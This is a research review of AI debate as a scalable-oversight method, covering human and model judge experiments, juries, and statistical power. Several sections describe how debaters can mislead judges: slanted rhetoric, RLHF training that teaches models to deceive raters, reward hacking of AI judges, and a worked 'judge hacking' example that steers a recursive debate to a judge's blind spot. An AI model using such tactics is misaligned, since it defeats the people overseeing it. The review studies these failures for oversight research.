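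GPT-4o also judged the debates, using personas with the kind of background participants had, including age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. With a persona, it was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. It is strange that GPT-4o did better with a persona than both people and GPT-4o without one, and the study did not establish why.

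The model judges with personas also did not closely match the human judges. After debates, the two groups agreed on 66% of claims. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 61%. The extra agreement is small, so the model judges are weak evidence about how a sceptic would respond to a debate.

### Beliefs that lead to the wrong answer

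Carro and colleagues sorted people by a general belief before asking them about a specific claim closely tied to it. For each of ten little-known developments, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one statement in each pair fitting the true version of the general belief and the other fitting the false version. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to accept that US policy in the 1970s was limited to exploratory research, when in fact the United States banned supersonic passenger flights.

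Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of up to 100 words per debater. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". This is a good argument to a judge who already believes that no such aircraft existed.

The five experiments involved 507 people. The table shows the two experiments in which each person judged alone and answered the same question before and after.

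| General belief | Protocol | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| True | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028). After the debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched from right to wrong. After consultancy, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Yet people's confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

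After the debate, people with the false belief had more than three times their earlier odds of being right, but they had started so low that they still did worse than chance. Neither their improvement nor the smaller one among people with the true belief is statistically significant when tested separately.

The starting accuracy of 41.3% depends partly on the experiment's design. Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, so they randomly dropped some members of any group that was too large. The average gain depends on this mix. If nine in ten people had held the false belief, and each group had gained as it did in the experiment, accuracy would have risen from 24% to 47%, a gain of 23 points. If nine in ten had held the true belief, it would have risen from 58% to 68%. The 16-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how much a debate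 would help a typical member of the public.

Differences in initial beliefs also complicate the comparison with consultancy, where more people happened to hold the true belief and accuracy started 10 points higher. After the help, the two groups differed by 9 points, about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The stronger evidence for debate is that accuracy rose in the debate group but not in the consultancy group.

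Another group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same development. For instance, after a debate about the US ban, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A debate that changes the underlying belief should improve accuracy on this question too. Accuracy was 58.4% on the new question, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. Accuracy on the new question was close to that of people who answered the same question twice, but it wasn't significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, so the evidence that people revised their general belief is only suggestive.

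### Model judges with and without false beliefs

Carro and colleagues had language models judge the same debates, first without giving the models any beliefs. The table lists six of these judges, including the one with the largest loss.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
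| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Gemma, a small open-source model, chose the right statement almost three times out of four before the debate but did no better than guessing afterwards. Irving and Askell feared this outcome for judges below their threshold.

The researchers' explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models' training data probably included most of the relevant facts, so the debater defending the correct answer had little to add, while the opponent could still cast doubt on those facts. The models in Khan's experiments had never seen the story, so debate could give them much more new information.

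The researchers then instructed the models to hold one of the general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards when it was told to hold the false belief, and rose from 91% to 93% when it was told to hold the true one. Debate thus moved it further in the direction it already leaned. Consultancy moved it the other way, from 11% to 21% with the false belief and from 92% to 75% with the true one. By contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief from 4% to 20%.

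It is doubtful whether these judges resemble misinformed people. Claude Sonnet 4 could answer 85% of the questions correctly without an assigned belief, so it was playing someone who lacked knowledge it had. The instructions also told it to answer authentically from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough, and these two instructions can conflict. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that keeps the false belief may just be giving more weight to the first instruction.

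### Slanted rhetoric

A debater can mislead a judge who has no false beliefs if the judge can be swayed by presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much presentation sways judges. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models accuse two suspects, the culprit and the innocent person whom readers had most often suspected. The debaters could interpret the evidence in competing ways but could not invent evidence. The judges read only the debate.

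For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 in which one side used slanted rhetoric. The four kinds of slant were early framing that colours later evidence, extra length, technical-sounding language and logical fallacies. Half the slanted arguments accused the culprit and half accused the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. After exclusions, the sample was 369 people, who each judged one debate and received a bonus if they named the culprit.

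The slant moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four kinds of slant ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually, and the experiment was too small to show whether the effects differ.

Speaking order seems to have mattered more than the slant. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a difference of 22 points. Moving the slant from one side to the other changed verdicts by about 17 points. The speaking-order figures also mean that judges believed the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong, so whether the accusation was true made a difference of about 4 points.

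However, the true accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the 22 points may partly reflect which stories were harder. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty, and all four had an innocent suspect chosen for looking guilty.

The researchers kept a slanted debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none of them the wrong way. This selection probably makes the 8.6-point effect larger than randomly chosen rhetoric would produce. But a model trained to win debates would also keep whatever works, and it could try far more than a few variants.

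The other feature probably matters more for debate as a protocol. The researchers slanted one side's speeches but left the opponent's speeches exactly as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent never answered the slanted version. An opponent who could respond might have pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon, and the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is about opponents who respond. The experiment shows that judges are susceptible to presentation, but not how much a competent reply would reduce that susceptibility.

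Both debaters could also use the same rhetoric. Even if it helps them equally, it may distract the judge from evidence that would have helped the honest one. Liu and colleagues propose using checklists and scoring rubrics, as in courtrooms and competitive debating, to make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide. They haven't tested this with AI debates.

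### Training against a judge's errors

Liu and colleagues told their models which rhetoric to use. Training on judges' verdicts can produce the same result without that instruction, because it strengthens whatever wins approval. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training models on ratings. People had a limited time to check a model's answers to QuALITY questions and programming problems. After the training, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, and they accepted more wrong answers than before.

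This arrangement is more like a consultancy than a debate, since the judge is short of time and hears from one model that nobody contradicts. Later researchers found the same problem when another model does the judging. In a self-play experiment, a model learns from its own verdicts on its answers, without an answer key. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a judge's verdict on an answer it is shown does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct, so this kind of training rewards persuasiveness.

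Training models to debate each other seems to make them exploit the judge less. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with ratings from an AI model, Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using only a model judge's approval as the reward. They report that a model trained alone learned to exploit the judge, whose rewards kept rising, and that training two models to debate each other reduced this. However, Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker model as judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

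It is less clear that the opponent works as the theory says. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a small-scale experiment in which a judge classifies an image after seeing only the parts that the agents choose. With a judge that never learned from the agents' behaviour, consultancy got worse as the agents grew more capable, while debate stayed level. But debate barely beat the much simpler method of showing the judge random parts of the image several times and pooling its verdicts. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mostly limits how far an agent can exploit the judge, instead of helping the judge find the truth as the complexity argument suggests it would. When they trained the judge along with the agents, debate was only about as good as consultancy.

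### Judge hacking

Judge hacking is winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that debate is vulnerable to it. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win.

A judge's errors are most dangerous in recursive protocols, which narrow the dispute round by round, because the debaters determine which step the judge ends up checking. In the prime-counting debate from the first section, suppose the judge checks the last number with a quick test that wrongly passes about one number in a million, including 2,047, which is 23 × 89. The test would look almost perfect on random numbers. Alice claims a total that is one too high, and in every round she adds the extra prime to her count for the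 half of the range that contains 2,047. Bob knows that this count is wrong and has to challenge it, so after thirty rounds the only number left is 2,047. The judge's test passes it as prime, and Alice wins.

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how the judge will do against a debater who looks for weak spots. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which comes closer to measuring performance against such a debater. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that when people review research done by AI agents, training will remove the mistakes the reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

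Most human experiments have measured average accuracy. Carro's researchers say their results don't cover the worst case, which Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial, because the debaters defended statements the researchers had written in advance. Liu's work on rhetoric comes closer to searching for judges' weaknesses, but the search was short.

One reply is that an honest debater can expose the judge's error. Bob could show that 23 × 89 = 2,047, and any judge who can multiply would see that the test had given the wrong answer. This works if the protocol lets the honest debater argue about the judge's method and if the judge will listen. It fails when the judge has no other way to check the mistaken belief, such as an intuition about which of two explanations is more natural.

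Others have tried to design protocols that tolerate some errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the human judge as a component that a larger procedure consults, and distinguishes noise from systematic error. The procedure can reduce the effect of noise by asking people the same question many times, but repetition doesn't correct an error that people make every time. Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone would decide on the value of ε, a quantity in Irving's assumptions about human error. If that value has to come from experiments with people, those experiments face the problem of average accuracy again.

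A protocol could also report uncertainty when a debate has led to questions unlike those people are known to judge reliably. This protects against false verdicts but leaves some questions without a verdict, possibly the ones that most need an answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe, lists "good human input" among the argument's requirements, alongside a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments.

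### Juries and voting

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a diverse jury could reduce judge hacking, because an argument that exploits one person's bias may not work on someone else. The mathematics behind this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, adding voters makes the majority more accurate (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025, *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*). For example, if independent judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven is right 71% of the time.

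By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%. A jury of people with the same false belief would be worse than any one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry, jury theorems are a reason to expect wise crowds only "in suitable circumstances".

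Carro and colleagues tested human juries using existing verdicts. They grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three and counted each jury's votes from before and after the debate.

| Groups of three | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Simple majority, where most members held the true belief | 66.7% | 83.3% |
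| Simple majority, where most members held the false belief | 19.4% | 41.7% |

Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any protocol tried with people, which fits the finding that more confident verdicts were more often right. Its lead over simple voting is two groups out of 72, far too small to establish that the weighting helps. Voting itself did about as well as the theorem predicts. People in the three experiments that supplied the votes were right 59% of the time after reading a debate, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time.

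Groups in which most members held the false belief improved as much as the others but were still right less than half the time. Collecting three votes does not help if two of the voters share a misconception. Discussion did not help either. In one experiment, people who had read the same debate talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed the question with two language models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not statistically significant.

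Carro and colleagues' panels of models show more clearly what happens when jurors are too alike. Each panel had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to hold the true belief and some the false one. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of three that had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Jurors tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, jurors in the minority abandoned a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time.

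Mixing different models reversed this. In mixed panels of seven, jurors in the minority switched away from a right answer 11% of the time and from a wrong one 28% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also gave each juror a different background persona, so the improvement can't be attributed to the variety of models alone.

Judges on a jury may make the same mistakes even when they are different models. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a separate automated judge had been confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of a jury of three language models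 was the same wrong answer. Neither study involved debates aimed at fooling the jury, where shared mistakes would presumably do more harm.

People probably differ from one another more than these models do, which is a reason to prefer human or mixed juries. But juries are less reliable against a debater who can search for claims that fool them. Suppose a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 1,000 claims, and each judge is fooled by an independent, random 10% of them. A single judge is fooled by 100 claims, a majority of three by about 28, and a majority of seven by about 3. The debater needs only one. With nine judges, fewer than one such claim would remain on average. But if all the judges share even one blind spot, the debater can exploit it however many judges there are.

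## Differences between judges in the same experiment

Some judges may make fewer mistakes than others, and the most direct way to find out is to compare people who judged under the same protocol. Few experiments allow this. No published debate experiment seems to have given its human judges a reasoning test and compared high scorers with low scorers, or to have compared judges by education. Khan and colleagues wanted judges with strong reasoning skills, but relied on referrals and the recruitment platform's vetting to find them. Existing comparisons group judges by carefulness, agreement with other judges, relevant experience, prior belief or confidence.

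### Clever judges and careful judges

The physics debates of Barnes and colleagues were unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour, which suggests that ability can't make up for a bad protocol. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of ability, because they gave no accuracy figures and didn't report how less able judges did on the same debates. They also looked for questions that smart, attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, so the judges' failures were partly due to the choice of questions. Even a cleverer judge can do little when the dishonest side's evasions keep the flawed step in its argument out of the transcript.

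They also doubted that screening Mechanical Turk workers for ability would be enough, because the workers rushed. A capable judge who rushes may do worse than an average one who reads everything.

In the hidden-story debates of Michael and colleagues, the two most accurate judges were both members of the research team, Michael and one other. Between them they judged 36 debates between people and got every one right. Judges as a whole were right 84% of the time, which leaves roughly 79% for the others. The two did comparatively worse in the other conditions. The second researcher concluded that more careful judging would have prevented many of the errors in debates, and guessed that it could raise accuracy to at least 90%, but was less hopeful about consultancy, where the judge has to outmanoeuvre a dishonest adviser and care alone may not be enough.

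Thirty-six right answers in a row are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 90%. Even a judge at the team's estimated ceiling of 92.5% would get 36 in a row right only about 6% of the time, so either the two judges were lucky or the estimate was too low. Picking the best two of 19 judges after seeing the results also favours lucky ones. Members of the research team knew the task unusually well, so their advantage may have come from familiarity rather than care or talent.

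Khan's classification of wrong verdicts gives a rough limit on the gain from better judging. Inattention, accidental choices, invalid inferences and mistaken intuition contributed to at most 36% of the errors in debates. Eliminating these faults would have raised judges' accuracy from 88% to about 92% at most. The limit isn't strict, since an exceptional judge might see through a badly argued case. But it suggests that ordinary differences in care change accuracy on this task by a few points at most.

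### Choosing judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues cut their 30 recruits to 21 without using an answer key, which is the closest thing to a test of Irving and Askell's hope that good judges can be found this way. The recruits first spent a week on 24 practice questions about magazine articles from the easier part of QuALITY, and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged 24 hard questions about stories, without feedback. The researchers dropped the quarter of recruits who agreed least with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. The two criteria ranked people in much the same way. The researchers checked the answer key only after this, and ranking the recruits by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement.

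This is encouraging, but it is almost guaranteed when most judges are right. On a two-option question, anyone who agrees with a correct majority is also correct. If the majority is right on 22 questions out of 24, a judge's agreement and accuracy scores can differ by at most two questions. The method fails when most judges share a mistake. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, selecting for agreement among the people with a false general belief would have tended to remove those who had answered correctly.

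Khan's judges also needed training in how to express confidence. During practice they saw a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many thought they could maximise it by always being as confident as possible. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for accurate probabilities, and had them all complete a calibration exercise on the forecasting site Metaculus, which took an hour or two. This exercise may have helped the judges give well-calibrated verdicts in the main test, but there was no comparison group that skipped it.

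Selecting judges by ability makes it harder to study differences between them. Khan's team dropped the recruits who looked weakest, Parrish's kept the best 16 of 32, and Bowman's left out the two participants who did best alone. Each decision made sense for its experiment but narrowed the range of ability. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and a filter removes exactly the least able 9 of 30 people. The variance in ability among the remaining 21 is about half what it was, so researchers need about twice as many judges to detect the same relationship between ability and accuracy. A real filter is less precise, so it narrows the range less.

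The 21 judges who remained varied less in debate than in consultancy, both in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. The extra variation in consultancy came from cases where the adviser argued for the wrong answer. When the adviser argued for the right answer, judges varied about as much as they did in debate. One explanation is that an opponent points out what a trusting judge would miss, so the verdict depends less on who is judging. If so, adding an opponent would most help people who are easily misled by a lone adviser.

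Chance could account for part of the pattern, though. Each judge assessed about 23 debates and 23 consultancies in the main test. If all 21 judges had been equally good, their scores would still have varied by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 points in debate and 9 in consultancy, where accuracy was lower. Each judge faced only about 11 dishonest consultants, so if judges were right 70% of the time in those cases, the standard deviation from chance would be about 14 points.

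### Experience when everyone sees the same AI answer

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* recorded each person's experience with medicine, law and constructed languages, and whether they had native-level English. None of these four characteristics significantly predicted the probability people gave to the right answer (p ≥ 0.26). In the second of two groups of recruits (39 people), those with native-level English gave about 37% higher odds to the right answer (p = 0.036). This was one of several exploratory tests, so the result may be due to chance.

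Knowledge may still help judges despite this result, because the analysis looked for a single effect of each kind of experience across all four subjects. If a quarter of the questions were about surgery, and medical experience raised accuracy by 20 points on those and by nothing on the rest, its average effect would be only 5 points. The researchers also recorded experience only as present or absent, which puts a former medical secretary and a surgeon in the same category.

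A bigger problem is that there was little difference between people to explain. Scores on the 48 questions had a standard deviation of 4 points among people who saw only GPT-4's answer and 6 points among those who also got its suggestions for checking it. Luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 6 points among people of identical ability. The scores of the ten people who saw no AI answer varied far more than luck would explain, so people did differ in how well they could research an unfamiliar question. Seeing GPT-4's answer apparently hid most of that difference.

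The study's statistical model also shows that differences between questions mattered more than differences between people. On a question where an average person would give the right answer a probability of 75%, someone one standard deviation better would give it about 80%. If the question were one standard deviation easier, the average person would give it about 88%.

### False beliefs, low confidence and spotting rhetoric

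Carro and colleagues offer the clearest comparison between better- and worse-informed judges. Four of their experiments used debate, each with different people. The table shows how accuracy changed between the start of the debate and its end, before judges discussed the question with each other.

| What people did | Gain, true general belief | Gain, false general belief |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone, same question before and after | 8.5 points | 24.4 points |
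| Judged alone, different question afterwards | −2.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Read the debate, then talked with other people | 6.5 points | 18.0 points |
| Read the debate, then talked with language models | 1.8 points | 6.3 points |

People with the false belief gained more every time, but the difference is not statistically significant in any single row. Three of the experiments asked the same question before and after the debate, so their results can be combined. The 181 people with the true belief went from 65% to 70%, and the 143 with the false belief went from 28% to 44%. The difference in gain is about 11 points, with a standard error of 5.6 (p ≈ 0.06).

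Carro's team point out that people who start lower have more room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because the false-belief group also gained more on measures that allow for this. Its errors fell by 22%, compared with 16% for the true-belief group, and its log-odds rose by 0.71, compared with 0.25. The researchers also sorted people by a separate question, which limits regression to the mean. The false-belief group were still much worse judges after debate, and were never right more than 48% of the time under any protocol. The comparison is about topic knowledge, so it can't show whether better reasoners gain more or less from debate.

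Carro's team also split judges by how confident they were before the debate. The less confident judges gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more, depending on where the team drew the line, but the difference was not significant (p > 0.15). The team treats low confidence as a rough sign of a wider capability gap between judge and debaters, but it is a poor one. In the experiment where people judged alone and answered the same question twice, those with the false belief were more confident at the start (61 on a 100-point scale) than those with the true belief (55). Low confidence may instead reflect a willingness to change one's mind, which helps when the better argument is also the true one.

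Another relevant skill is recognising when an argument relies on presentation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on slanted rhetoric, judges who identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, while those who failed to identify it chose it 63% of the time. The slant supported the true accusation in half the cases, so a judge unaffected by it would choose that side about half the time. The 48% therefore fits the idea that noticing the rhetoric protects people from it, but judges who have already rejected a side may be quicker to call its arguments slanted. Researchers could test which came first by teaching some judges to recognise the rhetoric and seeing whether their verdicts improve.

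### Who benefits from AI advice outside debate

There is much more research on AI-assisted decisions than on debate. According to *Confirmation bias*, the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks and gain on content-creation tasks. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The result for decision tasks is the relevant one here, because judging a debate is a decision task.

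Teams tended to beat both of their members only when the person was better than the AI, but this compares the team with its better member, not with the person alone. Suppose someone who scores 55% alone reaches 70% with an AI that scores 75%. The person has gained 15 points, but the team is still 5 points worse than the AI alone. So the review suggests that weaker people add less to a strong AI, but it doesn't show whether they gain less from its help.

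*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) directly compared how 140 individual radiologists performed with and without AI help on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited, and weaker radiologists did not consistently benefit more than stronger ones. The AI's errors strongly influenced the results, making the radiologists perform worse. This resembles Khan's consultancies, where judges varied most when the adviser was wrong.

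The radiologists were all trained professionals who received a prediction, so the study is weak evidence about laypeople reading arguments. It is still a reason not to assume that the least able people will gain the most just because they have the most to learn.

### Why null results say little

Most of these comparisons found no significant difference between judges, but they would probably have missed even a substantial one. The simplest test of whether ability changes the gain from debate needs four groups of judgements: able judges with and without debate, and less able judges with and without debate. It measures the able judges' gain minus the less able judges' gain.

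With accuracy near 75%, the sampling variance of each group's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.25 / *n*, or 0.1875 / *n*, where *n* is the number of independent judgements in the group. The comparison involves four such accuracies and the variances add up, which gives 0.75 / *n*. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, *d* has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, so

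*n* = 2.8² × 0.75 / *d*².

Detecting a 10-point difference in gain requires about 590 judgements per group, or 2,350 across four groups. Halving the difference to 5 points quadruples the sample, to about 2,350 per group and 9,400 in total.

Human debate experiments are far smaller than this. The main test by Khan and colleagues produced 953 judgements. Splitting these evenly into four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in gain of about 16 points. Their error analysis implies that better judging could add at most about 4 points.

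Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 200 people to detect whether the effect of the protocol depended on prior belief, assuming a medium effect size. "Medium" is misleading when answers are simply right or wrong, because an effect of that size means that the accuracy gap between people with true and false beliefs differs by roughly 45 to 50 percentage points between protocols. Their final sample of 507 people lowered the detectable difference to around 30 points, which is still very large.

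Their null result on confidence rules out little. With one or two hundred people in each half, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points or more on either side of the 4-point difference. The data are therefore compatible with unconfident judges gaining anywhere from several points less than confident ones to well over 10 points more.

These calculations also assume independent judgements, but repeated verdicts from one person are not independent evidence about ability. When ability is a trait of the judge, the number of judges matters as well as the number of judgements. With 21 judges, as in Khan's experiment, the correlation between ability and gain would have to be about 0.58 for an 80% chance of detecting it, even if the researchers could measure both perfectly.

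A better design would have each judge answer the same question before and after the debate. It would need fewer people because researchers could compare each person's two answers instead of comparing separate groups. In Carro's experiments, about a quarter of people changed their answer after the debate. At that rate, detecting a 10-point difference in gain would take about 390 people of each ability level, or 780 in total, about a third of what the four-group design requires. However, judges who have already committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. Recruiting people from both ends of the ability range would also help, provided that researchers measure ability on separate questions and don't drop the weakest recruits before the experiment starts.

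## Language models as judges of graded strength

A reliable comparison of more and less able human judges would take more people than any of the debate experiments described so far used. With model judges, researchers can cheaply show the same debates to a small model and a large one, collect thousands of verdicts, and repeat everything with a different protocol. For their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues used models in place of human non-experts to save money and time, and made about 5 million model calls. The results may not hold for people, since a model can be a weak judge in ways that a person is not.

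### Four judges and nine tasks

In the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing. It wrote four versions of each debate speech and kept the one it rated most persuasive. Four models acted as judges. Gemma 7B, a small open model, was the weakest. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were better and about equal, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself was the strongest.

Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions, each with two possible answers. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, as in the QuALITY experiments. Five hid nothing from the judge and used general exam questions, graduate-level science, school mathematics, formal logic, and TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The ninth task used questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process.

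Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Answering alone was a tougher comparison, and there the result depended on the judge.

| Judge, weakest first | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
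| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When judges could see everything the debaters could, debate failed for both the weakest judge and the judge that was equal to the debaters, probably for different reasons. Kenton's team think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro could presumably follow them, but the debaters were copies of itself, so it had little to learn from them. Debate did help it when the debaters could read an article that it couldn't. Its failure when nothing was hidden therefore comes from the missing capability gap, and a strong judge can still benefit from debaters who know more.

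The benefit for the mid-strength judges is less certain. GPT-3.5's gain is one of four comparisons, and a standard correction for that, multiplying the p-value by four, gives about 0.15. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also similarly good judges, so there is no obvious reason for debate to help only one of them. Kenton's team describe the benefit for these two judges as small or absent.

On the tasks with hidden articles, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the article itself. Gemma could therefore use the evidence when it had the full text, but not when two debaters quoted parts of it and argued about what they meant. Following a dispute seems to have been harder for a judge this weak than reading the source.

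The team also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. The judge had the evidence it needed on these questions, whereas human judges in debates about stories they couldn't read mostly went wrong because the honest debater left out the key evidence. The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, and six of them involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

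### When the critic is better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks for a better predictor of success than the judge's own strength. In its version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and a critic, who is not assigned a side, states whether it agrees. The judge sees the whole problem and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution unopposed. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

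The gains below are in points of macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
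| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than a judge who saw only the solution. The judges in those two pairings also checked less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's opinion as evidence instead of testing it. Because both problems appeared in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a mediocre critic, or whether a judge that doesn't check could benefit from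 a good one.

Across the table, a judge's ability to solve the problems is a poor predictor of how much it gains from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. But these percentages come from tasks of different difficulty. Among the three judges of code, the one that gained was also the best programmer, so a threshold in ability would also fit the data. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes the result as a threshold and reports that the same three pairings improved across code, logic and mathematics.

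Debate helped mostly by catching wrong solutions. It lowered the rate at which the three successful judges approved incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. A single critique was enough, since judges that saw only the critic's opening agreed with judges that saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts.

The three judges scored within 3 points of their critics. A judge that copied its critic would do the same, so the evidence that these judges were evaluating anything comes from the review of their written verdicts. The critics also had no incentive to mislead, because they could agree whenever they thought a solution was right. This makes copying them fairly safe, unlike copying a critic that is rewarded for attacking.

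### The same debates with a stronger judge

The most direct test of judge strength is an additional experiment on the programming problems. The experimenters kept every solution, speech and critique from the largest Qwen pairing and changed only the judge, using the 122-billion-parameter model that had done the debating.

| What the judge saw | Macro-F1, Qwen3.5-35B | Macro-F1, Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
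| Solution only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Solution and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

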